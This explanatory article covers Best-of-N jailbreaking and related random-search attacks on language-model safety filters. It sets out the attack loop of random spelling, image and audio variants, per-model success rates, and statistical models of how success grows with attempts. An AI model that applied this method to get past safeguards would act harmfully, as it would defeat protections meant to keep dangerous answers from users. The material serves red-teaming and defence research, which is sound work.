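# Heuristic search and random variation as attacks on the safety filters of language models

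## Safety filters and the search for inputs that pass them

Companies that run chatbots and other products built on large language models want those models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. They can train the model to decline these requests, and can also add a safety filter, which separately checks the model's inputs or outputs. Neither method works every time. A person whose request fails can reword it and send it again as often as the company allows, and someone who does this systematically is searching for a wording that gets through. The search may be blind, with each new wording drawn at random, or it may use the results of earlier attempts. Both kinds of search are older than language models, and much of what engineers know about them comes from optimisation, software testing and the fight against spam.

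### Three places to stop a request

An input filter examines the request before any model answers it. If the request passes, it reaches the target model, the language model from which the attacker wants an answer. The target model may decline the request in its own words because the developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, which is called refusal training. An output filter then examines the answer before the user receives it.

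Many systems lack one or more of these layers. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, separates system-level refusals, where the user gets an error message or nothing at all, from model-level refusals, where the model writes that it cannot help. In its tests, the commercial models had working filters, but the open-source models showed no sign of any. A user can often tell the two kinds of refusal apart and so learn which layer stopped the request.

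Filters also differ in how they decide. A fixed rule applies a test written in advance, such as a list of banned words, a pattern, or a limit on one statistic of the text. A learned filter is a trained model that gives each text a harm score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator blocks any text that scores at or above a threshold.

### The surprise-party filter

In an invented example, Maya's classmates are planning a surprise party for her, and Maya suspects something. The time and room are in the school calendar, which the school's assistant, a language model, can read when it answers pupils' messages. To keep the secret, the school checks each message with a filter before it reaches the assistant. The filter adds up points for certain words: 3 for "surprise", 3 for "party", 2 for "cake" and 2 for "balloons". The school has to choose how many points are enough to block a message.

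| Message | Points | Block at 3 or more | Block at 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is my surprise party? | 6 | blocked | blocked |
| Is there a party for me on Friday? | 3 | blocked | passes |
| Which party won the 1945 election? | 3 | blocked | passes |
| Where is everyone meeting to celebrate with me? | 0 | passes | passes |

With a threshold of 3 points, the filter catches Maya's second message, but it also blocks a harmless request from a pupil doing history homework, which is called a false positive. At 5 points the history pupil gets an answer, but Maya might too. No threshold helps with the last message, because it contains none of the listed words. The school could replace the points with a learned filter, trained on old messages that staff have sorted by hand. This filter might well catch the last message, but the school would still have to pick a threshold.

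Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured this trade-off on a complete system. Their learned filter, Jev, returns a probability in answer to a question the developer writes, and their target model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters. They used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless prompts from a test set for over-cautious refusals. Without a filter, the model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and failed to answer 1.2% of the harmless ones. When Jev blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more, 2.4% of the harmful prompts were answered and 10.8% of the harmless ones were not. The blocked harmless prompts included a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo, which scored 0.88.

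A threshold of 0.765 reduced the share of harmless prompts blocked to 4.0% and let the model answer 4.6% of the harmful ones. The effect of changing the threshold depends heavily on the harmful prompts. Those from the AdvBench collection had a mean score of 0.98, and almost none got through over a wide range of thresholds. Many more of the XSTest prompts, which averaged 0.87, got through as the threshold rose. An attacker's rewordings presumably resemble the XSTest prompts more closely. Thresholds also don't carry over perfectly to new prompts. One that Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned to block at most 10% of harmless prompts blocked 14.0% of those they had held back from the tuning.

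Adding an output filter helped only slightly. In another arrangement, Jev blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more, passed those below 0.3, and decided the rest by checking the model's answer. The answer check cut the share of harmful prompts answered from 6.5% to 5.6%, but raised the share of harmless prompts left unanswered from 1.6% to 4.0%. All these figures apply to people who ask once, in plain words, and give up if the filter stops them.

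### The attacker's problem

Write x for the request in its original wording and v for a variant, which is a changed version that keeps the meaning of x. The input filter gives the variant a score s_in(v), the target model returns an answer M(v), and the output filter gives that answer a score s_out(M(v)). With thresholds t_in and t_out, an attempt succeeds when all of the following hold:

- s_in(v) < t_in
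- s_out(M(v)) < t_out
- J(x, M(v)) = 1

J is the judge, the person or model that decides whether the answer counts as a successful attack. A refusal by the target model fails the last condition, since it gives the attacker nothing. The judge compares the answer with x, not v, because a correct answer to v may not answer x. If Maya asks when the next assembly is, for example, her message passes every check and gets a correct answer, but she learns nothing about her party. If she scrambles the letters of "surprise party" thoroughly enough, the filter finds no listed word, but the assistant can't tell what she is asking. With milder changes, the assistant may understand and decline, or it may answer and an output filter may detect the time and the room.

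Judges also make errors, in which they count a harmless or useless answer as a success. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted a prompt as answered when the reply passed their filter and contained no stock refusal phrase. They then hand-checked 40 replies in which the unfiltered model had supposedly answered harmful prompts, and found that six were safe.

The per-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that a single attempt at a given request succeeds. It depends on how the attacker draws the variants and usually also on how the model samples its reply, because most deployed models choose their words partly at random and can reply differently to the same message.

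The search depends on the available variants, the feedback and the attempt budget. Variants can come from spelling changes, paraphrase, translation or text added around the request, and some of these methods produce far more passing messages than others. Feedback is what the attacker learns from one attempt, which may be whether the message passed, a score, or the text of an answer. The attempt budget, N, is the number of attempts allowed for each request. In random variation, the attacker draws variants at random and ignores earlier results, as in the Best-of-N attack. Guided search uses earlier results to choose the next variant, and a score usually guides it better than a bare refusal.

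How much feedback an attacker can get depends on their access. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels:

- Full access. The attacker has the model's parameters and can observe its internal states. They can also compute gradients, which tell them how a small change in the input would raise or lower any value inside the model.
- Scores only. The attacker can send any input and gets numbers back, such as the probability of each possible next word, but cannot look inside.
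- Outputs only. The attacker gets the final text or the final label and nothing else.

The same levels of access apply to a filter, and an attacker may have more access to one part of a system than to another. Maya can see only the outputs of the filter and the assistant. This is less of a handicap than it sounds, because Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

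They use adaptive attacks, which somebody designs or tunes against the particular defence under test. They also give their attackers a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence holds at all, not how much computing power it takes to break. One well-known gradient method they cite runs 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of added text. An operator who can close accounts may reasonably care about how much computing power an attack needs, too.

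### Random search, fuzzing and spam

Control engineers in the middle of the last century had a related problem, with machines that had many settings and no formula for how performance depended on them. Rastrigin (1960), in *Extremum control by means of random scan*, proposed trying settings at random and described a device that did so. A mathematical analysis of how such a search converges followed in 1963. Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, credit Anderson with the first proposal and set out Rastrigin's fixed-step version. From the current point, the search takes a step of fixed length in a random direction, moves to the new point if it is better, and otherwise stays where it is. Although it is called random search, the method is guided, because the result of each trial decides where the next one starts, whereas a blind search would draw every point afresh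 from the whole space.

Solis and Wets recommend random methods when one can evaluate a function but can work out little else about it, which is roughly the position of someone who can query a filter but not see inside it. They proved that the probability of a search getting close to the best attainable value tends to 1, provided the search never permanently leaves out a region of positive volume. Searches that only look near the current point have no such guarantee and can get stuck. The proof makes an exception for isolated points. If a function has its lowest value at a single point, far below everything around it, random draws will practically never land there. By the same reasoning, random variation will practically never find the one unusual wording that passes a filter, and it works only if passing variants are reasonably common.

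In software testing, random inputs were enough to expose many failures. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) began after line noise on a stormy night put stray characters into one author's dial-up session and crashed ordinary programs. The researchers wrote a generator of random characters, called fuzz, and fed its output to 88 utilities on several versions of UNIX. Between a quarter and a third of the programs on each version crashed or hung. The method, now known as fuzzing, could search blindly because success was so easy to recognise. A program failed the test if it stopped or looped forever, regardless of whether its output was otherwise correct, and the random input did not have to mean anything.

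*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which the spammer incurs a penalty for every change to a message and receives a reward if the message passes. The spammer looks for the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that gets the message through, and makes them only if that penalty is less than the reward. Dalvi and colleagues point out that no spammer will alter an email so much that it stops selling the product, which is an early form of the requirement that a variant keep its meaning. They assume that the spammer knows the filter completely, which they concede is unlikely in practice.

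Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, can submit further messages, and learns only which ones get through. The filters were more elaborate relatives of the school's point system:

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i is in the message and 0 if not, and the filter blocks a message whose score exceeds a threshold. Unlike the school's rule, these are learned filters, because their weights w came from 500,000 emails that users had sorted. Words typical of spam got positive weights and words typical of legitimate mail got negative ones.

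Lowd and Meek proved that if all changes count equally, an attacker can find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In simulations on real email, the attacker came within 17% of the minimum in more than half of the successful runs. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. The attacker could not get started in 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other.

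Lowd and Meek's companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, compared attackers who could send test queries to the filter with attackers who could not. Both added innocent words to spam until half of the blocked messages would pass. This took 30 words with queries and up to 150 without them. The attack without queries depended on the source of the words, and it worked with words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam. Words picked at random from a dictionary made a message more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained random words that the filters had come to treat a typical dictionary word as a sign of spam.

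### What changed with language models

The spam filter was the only machine a spammer had to get past. A person then read the message, and people can usually understand text with odd spelling and stray words. In an attack on a language model, the target model has to understand the altered text. The attack is possible because large models can make sense of a good deal of damaged or roundabout text. But the target model can also recognise the request and decline it, and the attacker needs its answer, so getting a message past the filter is not enough.

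Researchers count successful attacks differently for models that sort texts into classes and models that write answers. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked both kinds. For models that sort texts into two classes, they counted the texts that a model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. No such mechanical test exists for models that write answers to harmful questions, so they had another language model, GPT-4o, judge whether the target had answered. They included only questions that the target had refused in their original form, because otherwise an answer it would have given anyway could be counted as a successful attack.

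The classification results also rest on the assumption that the attack leaves the true class of a text unchanged. The design of two tasks guarantees this, and Howe and colleagues checked samples from the others by hand. Their simplest attack keeps the original wording and adds random tokens after it, drawing new ones until it succeeds or the budget runs out. When an attacker rewrites the request instead, some of the rewrites will ask for something else.

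## Random variation of a prompt without feedback

An attacker can mostly avoid this loss of meaning by keeping the words and changing only how they look. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) did this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* with random capitals, shuffled letters and stray characters. Jailbreaking means getting a model to answer a request that its developer wants it to refuse. Their attack needs no knowledge of how the model works, yet it got harmful answers from every leading model they tried.

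### The loop

For each request, the attacker repeats four steps:

1. Draw a variant of the request at random.
2. Send the variant to the target model.
3. Have a judge decide whether the answer gives the attacker what the original request asked for.
4. Stop if it does, or if this was attempt number N. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The judge's decision determines when the search stops but doesn't affect the next variant, so the attacker could just as well send all N variants at once and check the answers afterwards.

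Suppose Maya's school drops its filter and instead trains the assistant to keep the party secret. Maya asks when her surprise party is, and the assistant declines. She then writes a small program that sends the question again and again, each time with different letters capitalized and different letters out of place. Nearly all the answers will be refusals or confused remarks about her typing, but the program keeps going until one contains a time and a room.

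The changes have to be large enough to make the variants differ but small enough to leave them readable. Hughes and colleagues chose settings at which people could still understand a request after all the changes, and did little tuning beyond that. They applied the same idea to models that accept pictures or speech. For pictures, they drew the text of the request in random fonts, sizes, colours and positions on a random background. For speech, they varied the speed, pitch, volume and background noise of a recording. They developed the attack while working on speech, where single changes had failed but random combinations worked.

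### Results on the models of 2024

Hughes and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each. GPT-4o judged the answers. Because it sometimes accepted worthless ones, extra rules excluded replies that were very short, only restated the request, or tried to decode the odd spelling without answering. People then read every answer that GPT-4o had marked as a success. They accepted any answer with information relevant to the request, even if it was incomplete, so the success rates include some fragments, although most of the accepted answers were comprehensive. The search for a request stopped once an answer was marked as a success and did not resume if a reviewer rejected that answer, which probably makes the rates at high N a little too low.

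| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@500 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 81% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 80% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 66% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 57% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 35% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 23% | 30% | 50% |

When the researchers sent each request once and unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one of 159 (0.6%), and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. In a test with one attempt per request, both models would have looked almost perfectly safe.

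On the Claude and GPT models, more than half of the requests that succeeded within 10,000 attempts succeeded within the first 100. On the Gemini models, the share was between 22% and 30%. The success rate was still rising at 10,000 attempts on most models, and Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the curves.

Some requests took far more attempts than others, and these were largely the same ones on every model. The researchers ranked the requests by the number of attempts each needed, and the correlations between different models' rankings were typically between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order.

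After 7,200 attempts, the success rate on GPT-4o was 56% with pictures, compared with 87% with text. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate with pictures was 33%. With speech, it was 71% on the GPT-4o model for live conversation and 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to their summary of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* on the Alignment Forum, the researchers warned other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, before publishing.

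### Two sources of chance

Chance enters each attempt twice, in the draw of the variant and in the model's choice of words. Write q(v) for the probability that variant v gets a successful answer when the attacker sends it. The per-attempt success rate is the average of q(v) over all the variants the program might draw:

p = E[q(v)]

The same p can have different causes. Suppose p is 1% for Maya's question. Every spelling might have a 1% chance of working, in which case she could just keep sending the same message. Or one spelling in a hundred might always work and the other 99 never work. Then repeating a failed message is useless, but once Maya finds the right spelling, she can reuse it whenever the plans change.

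Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that fitting curves to overall success rates mixes up several sources of randomness. He separates them by letting the attacker draw N variants and collect M replies to each one. For a single request, the probability of at least one success is then

1 − (E[(1 − q(v))ᴹ])ᴺ

The expression in the outer brackets is the probability that one randomly drawn variant fails M times in a row. Maya's 1% chance per message could mean that every spelling succeeds 1% of the time, or that one spelling in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do. If she sends 100 different variants once each, she has a 63% chance of success in both cases. If she sends one variant 100 times, her chance is still 63% in the first case but only 1% in the second. For a given number of replies, drawing a new variant each time is never worse than repeating old ones, and it is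 better whenever the variants differ in q.

Real models fall somewhere between Maya's two cases. Hughes and colleagues found roughly where with ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient at a time. They removed the variation by sending each request unchanged 500 times. They removed most of the model's randomness by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how the model chooses among possible next words. At temperature 1 it draws words according to the probabilities it has computed, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. Small numerical differences between runs can still occasionally change a reply at temperature 0.

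Varying the prompt worked far better than resampling the same prompt. With 500 attempts at temperature 1, variation was 3.5 times as successful on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which implies a success rate of about 7% for plain resampling. The paper's text gives ratios of 22 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it appears to have swapped the two models, because the success rates beside those ratios match the paper's own table only if the models are switched. If so, the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was between 2% and 3% with plain resampling and 57% with variation, and on GPT-4o it was about 19% with plain resampling and 66% with variation. When the request was an unchanged picture, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no harmful answer in 500 attempts.

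At temperature 0, resending the same text had almost no success on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, but random variation still worked. Over the full 10,000 attempts, lowering the temperature reduced the attack's success rate by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other models in between. So for most of these models, random changes to the input mattered more than random sampling of the output, though sampling accounted for a good part of Gemini 1.5 Pro's failures. An operator therefore can't stop the attack by making the model's replies deterministic.

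The researchers then sent each successful variant 100 more times. The table gives the average share of these repeats that succeeded.

| Model | Repeats at temperature 1 | Repeats at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

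On every model except the two Claudes, a successful variant failed about three-quarters of the time or more when sent again. The repeat success rates are still high compared with the per-attempt rates. Half of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not succeeded after 250 attempts, so p for those requests was probably well below 1%, while the average successful variant worked again 46% of the time. Easy requests raise that average, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some variants are much better than others.

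At temperature 0, most variants worked either nearly every time or almost never. The 51.7% average for Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore means that a harmful answer was the model's most likely reply to roughly half of the variants found on it. The rest had presumably succeeded because the model happened to sample an unlikely reply. On GPT-4o, only about a quarter of the variants worked reliably.

Hughes and colleagues looked for a pattern that would let an attacker predict which variants work. They showed the models lists of successful and unsuccessful variants and asked for a description of each list, but the descriptions did not differ in any useful way. They also found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the subject of the request. They conclude that the attack works because it adds variety to the input, not because of any particular change. Asking a model to describe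 a list is a fairly weak test, and a statistical model trained on thousands of successes and failures might do better.

In later studies, the results of plain resampling vary widely by model. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 harmful requests unchanged to six models at temperature 1. Going from 5 attempts to 80 raised the success rate from 58% to 98% on Vicuna, an early open model with little refusal training. The rate rose only from 7% to 11% on GPT-4o and from 5% to 9% on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

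Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model, 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. With a single attempt per request, none of their three judges found a success. After 100 attempts, a judge that only checked for stock refusal phrases counted every request as a success, and a stricter judge counted half. Many of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the question. Luo and Han found a success rate of only 9% on a Llama 2 model after 80 attempts, using different requests and a different judge, so the figure of one half should be treated with caution. Both studies show that repeating a request can be enough to get past a model's initial refusal.

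### What stood in the way of the attack

The 2024 experiments mostly tested refusal training. Google offers an optional safety filter with its Gemini models, and Hughes and colleagues switched it off, reasoning that anyone who wanted to misuse the model would do the same. This reasoning holds for a developer with direct access to Gemini, but not for someone using a product built on Gemini, where the operator decides whether the filter stays on. For those users, the success rates on Gemini may be much too high.

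The researchers also tested two stronger defences. Circuit breaking is a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce something harmful. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama model with this training, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama of about the same size. The company Gray Swan combines circuit breaking with other, undisclosed defences in a system called Cygnet. The standard attack succeeded on 5% of requests to Cygnet in up to 6,000 attempts, and an adapted version succeeded on 67%.

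None of this measures what random variation can do against a good learned filter placed before or after the model. One of the researchers behind *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* wrote in the comments on its LessWrong announcement that he or she expected such filters to change the slope of the success curve significantly. An output filter in particular might help. Scrambled spelling disguises Maya's question, but if the assistant answers in ordinary English, a filter that checks the answer can look for a time and room in readable text.

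Combining random variation with another known attack can raise the success rates further. When Hughes and colleagues did this, the number of attempts needed to reach 74% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 6,000 to a few hundred.

### Newer models

The attack kept working on the following year's models. In the conference version of their paper, Hughes and colleagues (2025) added that it also succeeds against reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the same LessWrong discussion, they had earlier reported a success rate of 69.2% after 3,000 attempts on the smaller o1-mini. This was close to the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-4o-mini's was nearer 90%, so the reasoning training seems to have helped somewhat.

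In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the text attack on GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. They too used 159 HarmBench requests, and they allowed 1,000 attempts at each. One automated judge put the success rate at 92.6% and another at 88.6%. The rate for GPT-4o-mini had been 85% after the same number of attempts. The comparison is rough, because people had checked the successes on GPT-4o-mini, while the newer study relied on automated judges. But the results give no sign that OpenAI's small models had become harder to attack this way.

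Biroli's more recent experiments address a different question. He used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and in most runs he added noise to the model's internal representation of the input, which an outside attacker can't access. He also set the amount of noise for each model so that typically 1% to 5% of attempts would succeed. This makes it easier to study how success depends on N and M, but the success rates therefore don't indicate how safe each model is.

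Simple disguises had much lower success rates on the strongest commercial models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. On two of the models, he also tried each request once under each of six fixed transformations, such as encodings and role-play, for almost 47,000 attempts per model. He counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the answer was harmful. The success rate was 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. An attack that revised its wording in response to the models' answers succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of the requests, respectively.

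These numbers are encouraging for the developer, but they don't show that Best-of-N has stopped working, because Franco used fixed transformations and allowed the attacker only six attempts per request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also looked very safe when Hughes and colleagues sent it each request once, but it complied with 78% of them after 10,000 attempts. Testing whether the newer models are different would require sending them thousands of random variants of each request, which Franco did not do.

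The research organisation FAR.AI measures the cost of an attack instead of its success rate. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many requests) for less than an estimated $14,000. Best-of-N starts a new search for every request, and the variant it finds may well fail the next time, so it doesn't provide a universal jailbreak. A model can therefore be expensive to break reliably and still occasionally give a harmful answer to someone who keeps trying.

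## How success grows with the number of attempts

For a single request, two numbers determine how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed: the per-attempt success rate, p, and the number of attempts, N. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attacker draws a new variant every time, earlier results have no bearing on later ones, and all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

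1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each message has a 1% chance of succeeding, Maya needs 69 messages for an even chance of finding out when her party is, and 299 for a 95% chance.

When p is small, (1 − p)ᴺ is very close to e^(−pN), so only the product pN matters. Suppose the school adds a filter that stops nine out of ten of the messages that would otherwise work. Maya's p falls to 0.1%, and she now needs 693 messages for an even chance and 2,995 for a 95% chance, ten times as many as before. Sending that many messages would defeat someone typing by hand, but it may hardly slow down a program. To keep Maya's chance below 1% over 1,000 messages, the school would have to reduce p to about 0.001%.

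The formula applies only if p is the same for every attempt. It no longer applies if the operator closes the account after a few blocked messages, or if the developer changes the model partway through.

### Why the average rises more slowly

Researchers usually report results for a whole set of requests. ASR@N, the attack success rate at N attempts, is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Since p differs between requests, its expected value is an average:

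ASR@N = E[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

The average success rate across many requests grows more slowly than the formula for a single request predicts. In the Best-of-N experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 41% of requests within 100 attempts. If every request had had the same chance of success on each attempt, the rate would have reached 93% after 500 attempts and 99.5% after 1,000. The actual figures were 57% and 63%.

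Two requests are enough to produce such a slowdown. Say Maya wants to know the time of the party, for which p is 20%, and the guest list, for which p is 0.1%. After 10 attempts at each, her expected success rate is 45%, nearly all of it from the first request. After 100 attempts at each, she almost certainly knows the time, but her chance of having the guest list is still below 10%, so her expected success rate has risen only to 55%. If p were 10% for both requests, it would be above 99.99%.

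The power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to their curves has this form:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a·N^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the attack. When ASR@N is close to 1, the left-hand side is nearly equal to 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests for which every attempt has failed. Under a power law, this share falls by the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. The formula for a single request gives a much faster decline in the long run, because the probability that every attempt fails shrinks by a constant factor with each additional attempt.

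In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the power law with the simple formula. The title refers to earlier work by Brown and colleagues, who had found the same power law in models' repeated attempts at mathematics problems. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted each request and problem from the two experiments separately. Each followed the exponential curve that the formula implies, and the power law appeared only in the average.

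Their explanation lies in the requests with very small p. After N attempts, nearly all requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded at least once, and nearly all those with p well below 1/N are still resisting. The curve at large N therefore depends on how many requests have a p close to zero. Suppose that the density of p, which describes how common each value is, behaves like C·p^(b−1) near zero. Replacing (1 − p)ᴺ with e^(−pN) and integrating over p gives

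1 − ASR@N ≈ ∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−pN) dp = C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(b) is just a number here. The result is a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density of p near zero must behave like p^(b−1).

If b is less than 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the test set contains many requests that almost never succeed, and the overall success rate rises slowly. If b is 1, small values of p are all about equally common. If no request has a p below some positive minimum, there is no power law, and the share of requests that still resist eventually falls exponentially. Something like this happened in the Best-of-N experiment with Llama 3 8B, an open model. Its curve rose faster than any power law, every request succeeded within the attempt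 budget, and the distribution of p had no long tail of very small values.

The reason p is distributed this way is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that test-set designers deliberately choose items of varied difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to notice and publish tidy power laws. If they are right, b describes a particular combination of model, attack and test set. Adding a few dozen very difficult requests to the test set could change b without changing the model.

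### A worked example

The Beta distribution is a convenient choice for p because it covers the range from 0 to 1 and has only two parameters. Its density is proportional to

p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1)

The second factor is almost 1 when p is near zero, so α takes the place of b. The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, which give an average p of 9%. It compares this distribution with a test set in which every request has the average p, and with one in which a defence has cut every p tenfold.

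| Attempts per request | Every p equal to 9% | Beta(0.4, 4) | Beta(0.4, 4), every p cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 8% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% | 40% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 89% | 74% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 96% | 89% |

In the Beta case, p is below 1% for about 30% of requests, below 0.1% for 12%, and below 0.01% for 5%. The shares that have still not succeeded after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts are slightly lower, at 26%, 11% and 4%. Halving the unsuccessful share takes nearly six times as many attempts.

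From 100 attempts on, the last column repeats the previous column's values one row later. In a test with 100 attempts, the defence lowers the success rate from 74% to 40%, but an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts gets back to 74%. Success on the difficult requests depends only on the product of p and N, so the one-row delay would be the same for any distribution of p. A defence that reduces p to zero for some requests blocks them however many attempts the attacker makes.

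### Predicting a large test from a small one

Sending 10,000 variants of each request is expensive, particularly on a large model. Feng and colleagues use the Beta distribution to predict the outcome from far fewer attempts, with a method they call SABER. If p follows a Beta distribution exactly, then

ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + N)]

and for large N this is close to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)]·N^(−α)

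The tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. The most accurate version of the method then starts from the success rate observed at n attempts and uses only α to extend it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α

In the worked example, 26% of requests resist 100 attempts. Multiplying by (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 0.4, gives 10.5% for 1,000 attempts, which is close to the exact value of 10.6%.

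SABER treats requests with no observed successes as part of a distribution of p that includes small positive values. A more obvious method would estimate p separately for each request, as the share of its n attempts that succeeded, and put that estimate into the formula for a single request. But a request with no successes in 100 attempts would then get an estimate of zero, and the tester would predict that it will never succeed. Its true p could easily be 0.5%, in which case it would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts.

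Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. To find the true rates, they made 10,000 attempts at each request for every combination. When predicting ASR@1,000 from samples of 100 attempts, SABER had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. For random spelling changes on GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by one of the judges, the true rate was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simple method 77.2%.

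The formula also gives the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. For the same attack on Llama 3.1 8B, Feng and colleagues predicted from 200 attempts that reaching 95% would take 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. Their predictions for two other combinations were off by 12% and 19%.

They also compared random spelling changes with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write text that an attacker adds to a request. With one attempt per request against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate, but by 15 attempts random spelling changes had overtaken it. After 1,000 attempts, the rates were 93% for random spelling changes and 75% for ADV-LLM.

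The fitted parameters explain the reversal. For ADV-LLM, α was 0.16 and β was 0.44, giving an average p of 27%. With both parameters below 1, most requests have a p near 0 or near 1, so the attack either works quickly or hardly ever works. For random spelling changes, α was 0.37 and β was 2.14. The average p was only 15%, but fewer requests had a p near 0. At large N, halving the share of resisting requests takes about 6.5 times as many attempts with random spelling changes and 76 times as many with ADV-LLM. The formula used by Feng and colleagues implies that a small α means slow growth with N, although they remark that it means rapid growth. A test with one attempt per request would have made ADV-LLM look more dangerous, even though random spelling changes are the greater danger when an attacker keeps trying.

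The Beta distribution is an assumption, and the fit was acceptable in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the others, too many requests had success rates near 0 or 1. The distribution also implies that ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows, because it gives no request a p of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests is unbreakable, so that ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. A small test can't measure π directly, because a request that has failed in 100 attempts might be unbreakable, or it might have a p of 1% or even 2% and have failed by chance.

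Testing more requests stabilizes the estimate of α more than making more attempts at each one. When Feng and colleagues simulated a total budget of 10,000 attempts, using the α and β of the worked example, the estimate was most stable with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. HarmBench has far fewer requests, so they had to spend their budget on repeated attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar statistical model but adjusts the sampling budget as results come in, instead of giving every item the same number of attempts.

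### Forecasting the most effective variants

SABER predicts what happens across many requests. A developer may also want to know whether a small test has missed a few unusually effective variants of a single request. If one spelling in 10,000 always works, a test of 900 random spellings will probably not include a working one. An attacker who tries 90,000 is almost certain to find one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such cases. They measure an elicitation probability for each query, which is the chance that a reply to that query shows the harmful behaviour, and corresponds to q(v) for a variant v. If an attacker sends N different queries once each, the chance of at least one success is

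1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_N)

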